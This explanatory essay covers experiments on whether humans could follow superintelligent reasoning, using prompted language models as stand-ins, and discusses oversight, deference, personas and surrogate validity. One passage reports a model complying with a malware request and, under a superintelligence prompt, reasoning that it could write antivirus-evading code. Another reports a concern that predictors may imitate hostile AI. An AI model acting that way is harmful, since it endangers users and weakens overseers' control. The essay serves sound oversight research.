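# Testing whether humans can follow superhuman reasoning when no superintelligence exists to supply it

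## What the experiments ask and why they need a stand-in

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. The usual definition, given by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014 and quoted in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), requires a mind to outperform people by a wide margin "in virtually all domains of interest". No known system meets it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, uses the word more loosely. He told the newspaper Die Welt that AI able to make scientific discoveries "humans cannot make on their own" would start to feel like superintelligence to him, as Fortune (2025) reported. A system with a single superhuman skill could meet his standard without meeting Bostrom's.

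Could people follow the reasoning of a system that met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence? The practical concern is oversight. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy warns that people who grow used to accepting an AI system's answers without explanation would be unable to tell when the answers became wrong or manipulative. A justification written for human readers would not be enough for oversight, because it may differ from the system's machine-native reasoning, meaning the steps the system actually uses to reach a result. Those steps may not use human concepts. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) urges researchers who study the insides of AI models to look for internal representations that are stable, affect what the model does, and do not map cleanly onto human categories.

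Experimenters cannot directly test whether people can follow a superintelligence's reasoning, because no superintelligence exists. Instead, they show participants a stand-in, a system or text that takes the place of that reasoning. The target is the future, more capable system that the experimenter wants to draw a conclusion about. One kind of stand-in is a projection, a current model's attempt to write out how a more capable system would reason. Its obvious weakness is that a model cannot write out reasoning better than its own.

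### Two opposed answers

Yampolskiy argues that some superhuman reasoning is beyond any human. His claim of unexplainability is that some decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. His claim of incomprehensibility is that, for some decisions, no human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation.

To support the first claim, he imagines a mortgage lender whose neural network weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that gave all hundred facts and all the network's weights would be useless to a reader, while one that named only the top two facts would be readable but inaccurate, since the other 98 also contributed and the two alone might have produced a different decision. He then generalises by comparing explanation to data compression. A useful explanation must be shorter than the full model and still keep everything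 relevant to the decision, but no lossless method can shorten every possible string of data, because there are fewer short strings than long ones. He concludes that some decisions have no explanation that is both short and accurate.

The second claim rests on the reader's limits. Human short-term memory holds about seven items, which Yampolskiy compares with a machine that holds a trillion. He also cites the theory of computation, which ranks abstract machines by the patterns they can recognise. A finite automaton, whose only memory is its current state, cannot recognise some patterns that a machine with more memory recognises easily. He argues that people and superintelligences will in practice differ in the same way.

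These arguments are weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. Strings that resist compression are typically random, and a system that reasons well about a world full of regularities need not produce many of them. The terms "fully accurate" and "completely" also set a standard that human experts seldom meet with one another, and Yampolskiy himself observes that people cannot explain how they recognise faces. He also grants that humans, given infinite time, belong to the same class of automata as the machine. Some reasoning probably lies out of practical reach, but the arguments don't show how much, or whether it includes the decisions that people most need to understand.

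The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, reaches a similar position by analogy. He imagines a series of memoirs by humans who serve ants. In one, a fungus is destroying the colonies and the humans may help only by passing on information. They can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infectious disease. In another, the humans farm anteaters for the satisfaction of killing them beside the nests, and the ants could not grasp the concept of an anteater farm even after the fact. Conitzer's main subject is how anyone could instruct a superintelligence, but this difficulty applies equally to following its reasoning, because it may think about options to which human concepts are "an awkward fit at best".

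He also explains that he needs an analogy because a human author cannot give a direct example of an option that no human could have thought of. Experimenters have the same problem with test material, since at least one human would understand any passage they wrote by hand to represent incomprehensible reasoning.

Conitzer considers the reply that there is "not much further to go". A superintelligence may understand each subject only as well as a very talented person could after a lifetime of study, or as well as a few generations of people could together. Humans could then still contribute, with effort and help. One version of the reply holds that human intelligence is already near the limit, which Conitzer finds implausible given how recently humans appeared. He takes more seriously the version in which language and culture keep extending what people can learn. But this version requires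 that nothing significant be permanently beyond human learning, and he does not see how anyone could be confident of that. He suggests that quantum physics may be evidence that some things are, since a century of work has produced little intuitive understanding of it.

The physicist David Deutsch is confident that people are universal explainers, meaning that a human can come to understand whatever anyone can explain. He argues for this in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that the online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces. There he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may exceed human brains just as quantum theory exceeds a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, much as pencil and paper have for centuries. If people lack something that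 no such aid could supply, then part of the world cannot be explained, and Deutsch regards that claim as equivalent to an appeal to the supernatural. He also takes up the ant comparison in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He says that brains are Turing-complete, which means that they can run any program given enough time and memory, and that people can add both.

Critics have attacked both halves of the dilemma. Against the first, a commenter in the online discussion says he could have taught his kindergarten self to manipulate the symbols of Boolean logic without the child knowing why he was doing it. A person can carry out a computation, with or without a notebook, and not understand it. Deutsch's defenders there reply that he never equated the two, but then the universality of computers no longer shows that human understanding is universal. Against the second,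 the Scientific American opinion column *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* argues that natural selection shaped human brains for reproduction, not physics, so a limit on what they can grasp would be an ordinary biological fact and nothing supernatural. The column, like Conitzer, offers quantum mechanics as an example of a theory that physicists accept because it works. Deutsch thinks quantum mechanics makes perfect sense on the many-worlds interpretation, so the example persuades only those who already agree with the column.

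The disagreement is partly about which reader each side has in mind. Conitzer assumes that human brains stay roughly as they are and that people use AI only as a tool to communicate with. Deutsch lets people add hardware until they match the machine. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, hosted by Joseph Walker, the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker made a related point about building AI. He said that what a universal machine could do with arbitrary time and computing power has to be narrowed down a great deal before it bears on practice. Claims about what a reader could understand with arbitrary time and computing power need the same narrowing.

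No experiment can refute either answer outright. Yampolskiy claims that some reasoning is out of reach, and any number of successes would not disprove this. Deutsch claims that people can understand anything in principle, so he can attribute any failure to a lack of time or knowledge. Patel challenged him with a survey in which 21 to 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level of literacy, and asked whether they could learn to explain quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, though they might first have to learn much of the culture around it. An experiment can still estimate how much of a particular system's reasoning particular readers follow, with a given amount of time and given aids.

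### What a comprehension test can score

A comprehension test measures whether a reader has understood a piece of reasoning. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds and tests explanations of AI decisions, have tried many versions, which together measure at least four abilities.

The most direct test is whether a reader can follow each step, which means saying what it claims and why it follows from the steps before. This is laborious to score, so some researchers use a proxy. Yampolskiy cites a proposal by Muggleton and colleagues to use the time people spend inspecting a program as a sign of how poorly they comprehend it. A reader can also follow every step without understanding the reasoning as a whole.

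Prediction is the most common measure. In *forward simulation*, the reader sees an input and an explanation and predicts the system's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the reader sees an input, the output and the explanation, then predicts what the system will do when the input changes. If the system is usually right, a reader who can solve the problem can predict its output well without any insight into the system. Hase and Bansal, who used both tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), therefore balanced the items between cases where the system was right and cases where it was wrong. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) finds that language models used in place of human readers can also bypass the explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats prediction as a minimal requirement and only one of several abilities that make up understanding, so even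 a score free of these problems is modest evidence.

A third ability is finding errors. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) scored it separately from prediction and from understanding of the model's structure, because good predictions might reflect a participant's intuition about the domain. Participants chose, from six options, the range of values where they believed the model was substantially wrong. In the mortgage example, a reader with this ability would know that the network misjudges people with irregular incomes, even if she could not predict its decision on every other applicant.

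In the most demanding test, the reader applies the idea to a new problem. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) describes earlier studies in which explanations derived from a computer's program taught people a winning strategy for a game and helped them rediscover merge sort, a standard method for sorting a list. Explanations did harm when understanding them took more effort than solving the problem unaided. The paper's title states that explanations written by language models "do not yet suffice" to teach people a strategy. *Transferable XAI* (2026) goes further and tests whether people can carry what they have learned about an AI system from one domain to another.

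Asking people whether they understood is a poor substitute for any of these. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* warns that people's answers may depend on how well they know the domain. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* treats such answers as measures of *perceived* understanding, which has to be checked against demonstrated ability case by case.

All four abilities differ from verification, which is establishing that a result is correct. Chess players trust a strong engine's move "because the engine wins, not because we understand it" (*The Industrialization of Research*, 2026). In mathematics, a computer can check a formal proof that no mathematician has understood. Error-finding is the ability closest to verification and is easily confused with it. Someone who understands the reasoning can point to the step where it failed, and may foresee the failure, whereas comparing a prediction with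 the facts shows only that the reasoning failed. According to *The Industrialization of Research*, if people had only verification, they would have theories that predict accurately, but scientists could not argue about them, extend them, or foresee where they would break down.

### Carrying a result from the stand-in to the target

Medical researchers have long used substitutes for the outcomes they care about. Waiting for deaths makes a drug trial slow, so they often measure a surrogate endpoint, a quicker outcome that they expect to track the true one. The best-known failure of a surrogate endpoint involves irregular heartbeats. A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, in which the left ventricle contracts before it has filled. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts the standard reasoning that extra beats can degenerate into fibrillation, which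 kills, so a drug that suppresses the beats should save lives. The drugs encainide and flecainide did suppress them.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also saved lives. Its investigators randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo, and they admitted only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so everyone in the trial had already passed the surrogate test. After a mean of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 percent) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent), according to Journal Watch (1991). Deaths from arrhythmia, which the drugs should have prevented, numbered 43 on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that suppressing mild arrhythmias after a heart attack does not improve survival and can increase mortality.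 Doctors had measured the heartbeats correctly but had wrongly assumed that suppressing the extra beats would help patients survive.

The statistician Ross Prentice published a criterion for valid surrogates in the same year that the first CAST results appeared, in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). In plain words, once researchers know how the surrogate behaved in a patient, learning which treatment the patient received should tell them nothing more about the true outcome. If *T* is the true outcome, *S* the surrogate and *Z* the treatment, then

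P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

The surrogate must reflect every way the treatment affects the outcome. Encainide and flecainide evidently affected survival in a way that the count of extra heartbeats did not reflect, and the investigators could not identify what it was.

The same thing could happen with explanations. Rewriting a stand-in's reasoning in simpler language might raise readers' comprehension scores. But if the same rewriting, applied to a superintelligence's reasoning, dropped the considerations that drove its decision, readers would understand the superintelligence less. Yampolskiy's mortgage explanation, which gives only two facts, is a small example of such an omission.

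*Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules* (2025) lists some of the alternatives to Prentice's criterion that statisticians have proposed. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) applies surrogate validation to AI products, to determine when offline tests are enough to decide on a release. But researchers need data on the true outcome to validate a surrogate. CAST provided that data for heartbeats, and released products provide it for offline tests. Nobody has observed the true outcome for a superintelligence, so the link from stand-in to target has to rest on argument.

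Social scientists discuss such arguments as questions of external validity. In *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), Athey and Imbens quote a standard account in which the issue is whether a causal relationship holds over "variation in persons, settings, treatments, and outcomes". For comprehension experiments, this account gives three conditions.

1. **The stand-in's reasoning is hard for the same reasons as the target's.** A text can defeat its reader because it is long, because it is badly written, because it presupposes specialist knowledge, or because it uses concepts for which the reader has no counterpart. Yampolskiy's point about memory concerns length, and Conitzer's ants lack concepts. A very long calculation made of familiar steps would test the former and give no information about the latter. Pearl and Bareinboim, in *External Validity* (2015), cover a related problem,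 predicting the effect of one version of a treatment from experiments with a different version. Their tools require a causal model of the situation, and for a superintelligence that model would be mostly guesswork.

2. **The participants resemble the readers who matter.** Those readers might be a team of specialists with months to spend and AI assistants to help them, or an official with an afternoon. Volunteers who give an experimenter one hour resemble neither group very closely. Time and tools count here as much as talent does, since Deutsch's whole case depends on them.

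3. **The score measures understanding.** A participant may predict well by solving the problem independently, or may confirm an answer without grasping the reasons for it. A high score then reveals little about comprehension even of the stand-in, and still less about the target.

### How far a success should move opinion

A short calculation shows how much depends on the first condition. The numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. Suppose that someone begins with a probability of 0.5 that humans can follow a superintelligence's reasoning. If they can, readers in an experiment would follow the stand-in with probability 0.95. If they cannot, readers would still follow the stand-in with probability 0.85, because it is much easier than the target. The readers succeed. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

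(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 0.53.

The experiment has barely changed the estimate. Now suppose the stand-in shares more of what would make the target hard, so that readers would have only a 0.30 probability of following it if the target were beyond them. The same success then raises the probability that they can follow the target from 0.5 to 0.76. The table also lists what we would learn from each experiment if the readers failed.

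| Chance of following the stand-in if humans can follow the target | Chance if they cannot | Probability after success | Probability after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.07 |

Failure is more informative than success in both rows, and with an easy stand-in only failure shifts opinion much. This assumes that readers who could follow the target would almost always follow the stand-in (probability 0.95). A badly written stand-in, or too little time for participants, would lower that probability and make failure less informative.

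Repeating an easy experiment helps less than it seems to because results from the same stand-in are not independent. If the stand-in makes the experiment easy for a reason that does not apply to a superintelligence, that reason affects every repetition. Even if ten successes with the first stand-in were independent, they would raise a probability of 0.5 only to about 0.75, slightly less than one success with the second would.

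## A current model told to reason as a superintelligence

A projection, the simplest stand-in for a superintelligence to produce, is text that a current language model writes when told to reason as one. An experimenter gives the model this instruction and a problem, then shows the text to human readers. No credible published study appears to have done this and measured how much the readers understood. The evidence on whether it would be worth doing comes from an old argument about predicting minds more capable than one's own, and from experiments that tested parts of the procedure for other reasons.

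### How a prompt produces a projection

Given some text, a language model computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers train the model to predict a huge collection of text, mostly written by people, and then adjust it to follow instructions. The experimenter's prompt, for example "You are a superintelligence far beyond any human", is the start of a text that the model continues.

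*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) analyses what such a prompt does if the model is purely a predictor. Such a model has learned how the world gives rise to the text in its training data. It infers the circumstances most likely to have produced the prompt, then predicts what text would come next in those circumstances. On this account, the prompt selects which of many possible authors the model imitates but doesn't add to what the model can do.

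No superintelligence wrote any of the model's training text, but novelists, philosophers and safety researchers have written a great deal about superintelligence. The most likely author of a page that opens by claiming superhuman intelligence is therefore a person writing fiction, and the model may imitate that person. Hubinger and colleagues found weak evidence of this in one version of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022. They showed it excerpts from newspaper articles with changed dates and asked whether each excerpt was authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date. Its answers were erratic, though. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, and the researchers are only weakly confident that it treated text about the future as fiction.

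A model told to reason as a superintelligence can take its style from human writing, but whether it solves anything depends on its own ability. Suppose the experimenter asks for the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large for any known method to factor in a practical time. The model may give two factors in the calm tone of a superintelligence, but anyone with a computer can multiply them and see that they are wrong. If the question were how to run the world economy, readers would have no such check, and an equally empty answer could seem too deep to follow.

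Models trained further on human feedback may not behave as pure predictors, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure how well their account of models as predictors applies to them. Such a model might treat the prompt as a user's request and reason as well as it can, but its own ability would still limit its reasoning.

### Predicting a player who is better than you

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge met this limit when he wanted to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. He attempted a similar story, and the editor John Campbell replied that "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vinge's Law*, an entry in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, quotes the letter and gives the rule the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky derived from it, that a character cannot be significantly smarter than the author. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993),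 Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future" for this reason.

Chess provides an argument for the rule. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If a spectator could predict exactly which move Deep Blue would make in every position, she could make those moves herself and play as well as it did. She cannot play that well, so she cannot predict all its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the argument to domains too complicated for perfect play. Noughts and crosses is simple enough that anyone can learn the best move in every position, so a superhuman player could not play it any better.

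A spectator who can't predict Deep Blue's moves can still predict the result, because she knows that it plays to win and usually does. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how, as we come to think a player is stronger, we become less sure of its next move but more sure of how the game will end. We can sometimes recognise good design without knowing the goal. If explorers found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could tell that it moved electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for.

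A projection can therefore be right about outcomes and constraints. A model can predict that a superintelligence asked to design a bridge would produce one that stands up, wastes little material and keeps loads within the strength of the steel. But if the design requires an idea the model can't come up with, the model has to leave that idea out or make something up.

The same entry describes an imaginary player, RandomBlue, that closely resembles a projection. In each position, you assign a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those probabilities. On any single turn, you have the same expectations of both players. But you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because its moves rely only on your knowledge of chess. A model that writes as a superintelligence likewise draws each step from its own expectations about what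 a superintelligence would write, so the text can't contain any insight that the model lacks.

If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect to do worse than you had supposed, because its search has probably found something you missed. An unlikely move from RandomBlue should make you expect to win sooner, because the move was chosen by chance and you were right to think it poor. Similarly, a strange step in a real superintelligence's reasoning would often be the valuable one, while a low-probability step in a model's projection would more likely be a mistake. Readers who practised on projections might therefore learn to discount the steps they would most need to take seriously from a real superintelligence.

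A current model told to reason as a superintelligence can still produce sound steps that a particular reader finds difficult, because current models know more than most people about many subjects. But the model could have produced the same steps under an ordinary prompt, so the pretence doesn't cause the difficulty.

A commenter on the Vinge's Principle entry objects that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by working through its calculations on paper. That is correct, so the argument is about what someone can predict with limited time and her own skill. The objection doesn't support projections, though, because working through a superintelligence's calculations would require its program, which nobody has.

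Vinge distinguished weakly superhuman minds, which think as humans do but much faster, from strongly superhuman minds, which are better in some way that speed does not provide. As an illustration, he asks whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would arrive at any human insight. An experimenter can imitate the weak kind by letting a model work on a problem for hours, keeping the best attempt, and presenting it as if it had come instantly. Novelists do the same, and Arbital cites the writer Larry Niven's remark that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. The resulting text would test whether readers can follow long, dense reasoning, but not whether they can follow concepts that humans lack. Vinge also thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, so a model that has learned from such speculation will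 probably assume it too.

### When could a predictor produce superhuman work?

A language model has read far more than any novelist and may be able to do things that no writer in its training data could, so it might seem to be an exception to Vinge's Law. Hubinger and colleagues consider when a predictor could produce better work than any human, and they identify two separate limits on this.

One limit is that the model writes what it predicts a document's likely author would write. Researchers gave a GPT-3.5 model the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", which refers to the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The model answered that no single solution existed and listed some general steps, much as a real article with that title probably would. The researchers then changed the title so that the document appeared to be a technical report from ARC, a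 research group in the field, and the model wrote an introduction promising a full solution. They think this seems to be the model's best attempt, though they say they can't know. The passage they print describes what the report will contain but doesn't include a solution.

The range of plausible authors changes over time. A predictor continuing "an exceptionally strong chess game" in 1990 would have imitated a grandmaster, while in 2022 it would have imitated a chess engine, because by then the strongest games came from engines. The training data contain a record of superhuman chess but not of superintelligence in general. A model that predicts text as if it were written in the present will not show a superhuman ability, even if it has one, when no present-day author could plausibly have written the result.

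The model's own ability is the other limit. Hubinger and colleagues say that asking for more than a model has will often bring out the most that it has, and nothing beyond. As a rough summary of their account,

quality of output ≈ min(ability of the model, ability of the author it imitates).

Suppose a model has an ability of 80 on an arbitrary scale, and a plain prompt leads it to imitate an author at 60. A prompt that suggests an expert at 90 raises the output to 80, and so does a prompt that suggests a superintelligence at 1,000. The argument from chess is consistent with this, because a predictor may surpass the humans who wrote its training text even though its imitation of an author cannot exceed its own ability. If a model already reasons at a superhuman level in some field, experimenters can show readers that reasoning directly, without asking the model to pretend to be a superintelligence.

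Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor asked for superhuman work may imitate a hostile AI system, so they advise against asking for more than the model can deliver. To find that limit, they propose writing a series of increasingly ambitious prompts, measuring performance under each, and stopping when it no longer improves. Before showing readers any text, an experimenter could use the same series to check whether the word "superintelligence" affects a model's ability.

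### What happens when a model plays an expert

Researchers have run a version of this check with personas, which are instructions to answer as a particular kind of person. The min rule predicts that playing someone less able than the model will lower its performance, while playing someone more able will help only if the plain prompt wasn't already eliciting the model's full ability.

*Prompting Science Report 4* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) found roughly this pattern on difficult academic benchmarks. Prompts such as "You are a world-class physics expert" did not reliably improve accuracy, and telling the model it was an expert in the wrong field sometimes reduced it. Telling the model it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler often reduced accuracy. The Wharton School researchers tested six models on graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law, according to Knowledge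 at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert personas made models less accurate in some tests. They gave six models twelve personas, each in three lengths. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, accuracy was 71.6 percent with no persona, 68.0 percent with the shortest expert persona and 66.3 percent with the longest. In one example, a small model was asked for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Without a persona, it reasoned that only a double one totals less than 3 and correctly answered 35/36. With a mathematician persona, it wrongly counted nine outcomes that total less than 3.

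Long expert personas did raise some scores on MT-Bench, where another language model grades written answers out of ten. Scores rose by 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science questions, but fell by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues think the science persona helped by producing a structured format that the grader preferred, not by giving the model new knowledge. They suggest that the losses may occur because a persona pushes the model towards following instructions at the expense of recalling facts.

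Two of their models had learned to write long reasoning by copying a stronger model's output. Almost any persona improved these models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, and an expert persona helped no more than an irrelevant one. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the longer prompt, which seems to trigger more reasoning. So if a superintelligence prompt raised a model's accuracy, the experimenter would have to compare it with an equally long prompt about something else before crediting the word "superintelligence".

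This evidence is indirect. The personas were human, some of the models were small by 2026 standards, and earlier studies that Hu and colleagues review had disagreed about whether personas help. A participant in an AI safety course did tell a model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that it was superintelligent, but the project, which took about four days, tested its behavior rather than how well it reasoned. In 30 text adventures that score players for lying, stealing and seeking power, the model behaved slightly worse than under its usual prompt, but it played each game only once and the difference was not statistically significant. It also refused more of 400 harmful requests than it did under the usual prompt.

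In the excerpts the participant selected from the model's reasoning, the model complied with a request for malware under the ordinary prompt because it reasoned that it lacked the skill to write anything dangerous. Under the superintelligence prompt, it reasoned as if it could write malware that antivirus software would miss. This contrast is more useful here than the scores because it shows that the prompt changed what the model wrote about its ability, though nobody tested whether the ability itself had changed. A reader of the results who had informally tried similar prompts suggested running them on a standard science benchmark, but strongly doubted that they would make a difference.

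### Chess models that outplayed the players they learned from

One well-known experiment appears to contradict this. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models only to imitate weak chess players, and some played better than every player they had learned from.

The researchers drew their training data from about a billion human games on the website Lichess. They trained one model on games by players rated up to 1000, another on players up to 1300, and a third on players up to 1500. The models were trained only on the written moves of each game, without the board, rules or ratings. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess engine, at three of its weaker settings. The first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above the players whose games they were trained on, but the third did no better than the players in its training data.

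The gain depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how a program picks from the model's probabilities. Suppose in some position 40 percent of players choose the good move and 20 percent choose each of three bad ones. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly and picks moves in proportion to them also finds the good move 40 percent of the time. Lowering the temperature exaggerates the differences between these probabilities. In the usual method, the program raises each probability *p* to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one.

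| Temperature | Chance of the good move | Chance of each bad move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 5% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature near zero, the model always makes the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the model needs a low temperature to outperform the best player. At temperature 1, its average result is the average of the players' results, which cannot exceed the best player's result.

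Voting can also combine what different players know. Suppose there are four players and four kinds of position, with four possible moves in each. Each player knows the good move in a different kind of position and guesses at random in the other three, so each is right 44 percent of the time overall. In any position, one player knows the good move and the other three each choose it a quarter of the time. The good move therefore gets 44 percent of the votes on average, against 19 percent for each alternative. At low temperature, the model picks the move with the most votes, so it is right every time.

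This works only when the players' mistakes differ. If 40 percent of them fall for the same blunder and 30 percent find the good move, picking moves in proportion to how often players choose them finds the good move 30 percent of the time, and voting never does. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a lack of variety explains the failure of the third model. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who makes random slips. Consistent with this, moves were less varied in the data with the higher rating limits, although they could measure variety only in positions that occurred often.

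By Stockfish's estimates, lowering the temperature raised the weakest model's average chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position, from 37.8 to 40.0 percent. In a few positions the gain was more than five points. The improvement came from avoiding some serious blunders, while the model mostly kept playing as before.

The effect is real but gives little support to projections. Nobody told the chess models to play like champions, and the improvement came from how the program picked moves. The improved play was also more conventional than the games in the data, because voting favours whatever most players would do. A language model that improved in the same way would make fewer slips in its reasoning, which should make it easier for readers to follow. Zhang and colleagues say the effect is not evidence that a model can produce solutions "that a human expert would be incapable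 of devising".

### When readers fail because of the style

Suppose someone ran the comprehension experiment anyway and most readers got lost. The idea might have been too hard for them, or the model might just have written unclearly because it had been told it was beyond human understanding.

A current model told to reason as a superintelligence will probably become harder to follow without reasoning any better. The persona studies found that a prompt readily changes tone and format, even when it doesn't improve accuracy. Much human writing about superintelligence presents it as incomprehensible. Vinge's essay, for example, ends with the physicist Freeman Dyson's definition of God as what mind becomes "when it has passed beyond the scale of our comprehension". A model that imitates such writing is likely to leave out steps, invent terms and speak in riddles. Imitating the style of a brilliant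 thinker is also far easier than matching the thinking. Arbital quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that Hollywood tries to portray genius without doing any of the thinking, and a language model can do the same.

This method can also overestimate how well humans would follow a superintelligence. Developers train chat models to be helpful, so a model told to reason as a superintelligence may still explain its reasoning carefully. Readers would then do well because the model had adapted its text to them, but a superintelligence's machine-native reasoning might not be adapted to human readers.

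Obscurity removes most of what an experiment could teach. In the earlier calculation, a failure with an easy stand-in lowered the probability of human comprehension from 0.5 to 0.25. Now suppose that the text is so badly written that readers would follow it with probability 0.40 if humans can follow a superintelligence and 0.35 if they cannot. After a failure the probability is

(0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.65) = 0.48.

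The experimenter has learned almost nothing from a result that looks dramatic.

### A better experiment

An experiment can separate the effects of hard ideas and obscure writing if it varies them independently. It first needs problems with answers that anyone can check, such as mathematical puzzles with a single numerical solution. The model must be able to solve them, and a trial with similar participants must show that most people cannot. For each problem, the experimenter prepares a second one that looks different but needs the same idea.

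Before recruiting participants, the researcher runs the model on the problems many times with each of three prompts. The first is plain, the second tells the model that it is a superintelligence, and the third is as long as the second but describes an irrelevant character. If accuracy is the same under all three, the simulated superintelligence has the same ability as the ordinary model, and she should say so when reporting the results.

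She then randomly assigns participants to one of five groups. The first reads the model's plain solution, and the second reads the projection. The third reads a plain rewriting of the projection, which specialists have compared with the original to make sure that every step is still there. The fourth reads a meaningless control text of the same length and style as the projection, which she makes by joining sentences from projections about other problems. The fifth reads no explanation. Every group sees the same correct answer to the original problem, so knowing the answer cannot account for any difference between them. The main score is the share of participants who then solve the second problem.

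The numbers below are invented to show how the comparison would work.

| What participants read | Share who solve the second problem |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 20% |
| Meaningless control | 20% |
| Projection | 45% |
| Projection in plain language | 68% |
| Plain solution | 70% |

The rewriting recovers 23 of the 25 points separating the projection from the plain solution, so nearly all the difficulty was in the prose. Without the rewriting, the experimenter might have concluded that superhuman reasoning is hard to follow. Readers of the projection did learn something from its content, since the control, an equally grand text with no argument, left people where they started. If the rewriting had reached only 50 percent, the steps themselves would be the likelier cause of the difficulty, provided the specialists had done their work well.

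By the standard formula, a study would need only about 57 participants in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the 25-point gap. Detecting the two points that remain after rewriting would take about 8,400 in each group, so a small study could not support a conclusion of "no remaining difficulty."

Participants should also rate how well they think they understood each text. If they gave the meaningless text ratings as high as the projection's, the ratings would be useless as a measure of comprehension, and any earlier study that relied on such ratings would be in doubt.

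The experimenter should randomize the claimed author separately from the text. She tells some participants that a superintelligent AI wrote the text, others that an ordinary chatbot did, and others that a mathematics student did, and she uses all three labels with every kind of text. Otherwise, readers of the projection would differ from readers of the plain solution in what they believed about the author as well as in what they read. A reader who thinks a superintelligence wrote a passage may give up on it sooner or work harder at it. Because some of the labels are false, the experimenter should tell participants the truth afterwards.

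Even with this design, the model cannot reason above its own level. Yudkowsky's advice to novelists, which Arbital summarises, suggests a partial workaround. An author can plant the materials for a solution in earlier chapters, or choose only puzzles that the character can solve, though Yudkowsky says of these devices that "you cannot get something for nothing". An experimenter can likewise give the model a solution that it could not have found alone, perhaps one that specialists took years to work out, and ask it to present the reasoning as a single line of thought. That reasoning could be far above the participants' own level. But some human had already understood the solution, so the experiment would measure how far one group of people can follow another's reasoning.

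### What a projection can still test

Projections could help experimenters choose how to present difficult reasoning. A team that planned to show people output from a more capable system could first use projections, which cost almost nothing to produce, to test whether readers do better with a summary at the top, the chance to ask questions, or an extra hour. The results might not hold for the more capable system's output, but the team would at least learn which of its tests were too easy or badly worded.

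A projection might also work where readers judge outcomes and constraints without seeing the steps, since by the argument from chess a weaker mind can get those right. Participants could receive a proposed design, its goal and a list of limits it must respect, and decide whether to approve it. Half the designs would break one of the limits. This task is closer to verification than to comprehension, and it is a realistic version of how an official with limited time might have to deal with a superintelligence.

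The strongest use of this stand-in is to study deference, meaning a reader's willingness to accept a claim because of who appears to have made it. Yampolskiy's warning about oversight concerns this habit. The stand-in's lack of superhuman ability matters much less here, because deference depends on what readers believe about the source. The experimenter has participants answer a problem, shows them a text that argues for a wrong answer, and counts how many who had been right change their minds. If 15 percent switch when they think a student wrote the text and 40 percent switch when they think a superintelligence did, the difference of 25 percentage points is due to the label alone. The meaningless control is useful here too. It contains no argument, so anyone who abandons a correct answer after reading it has yielded to the label or the style.

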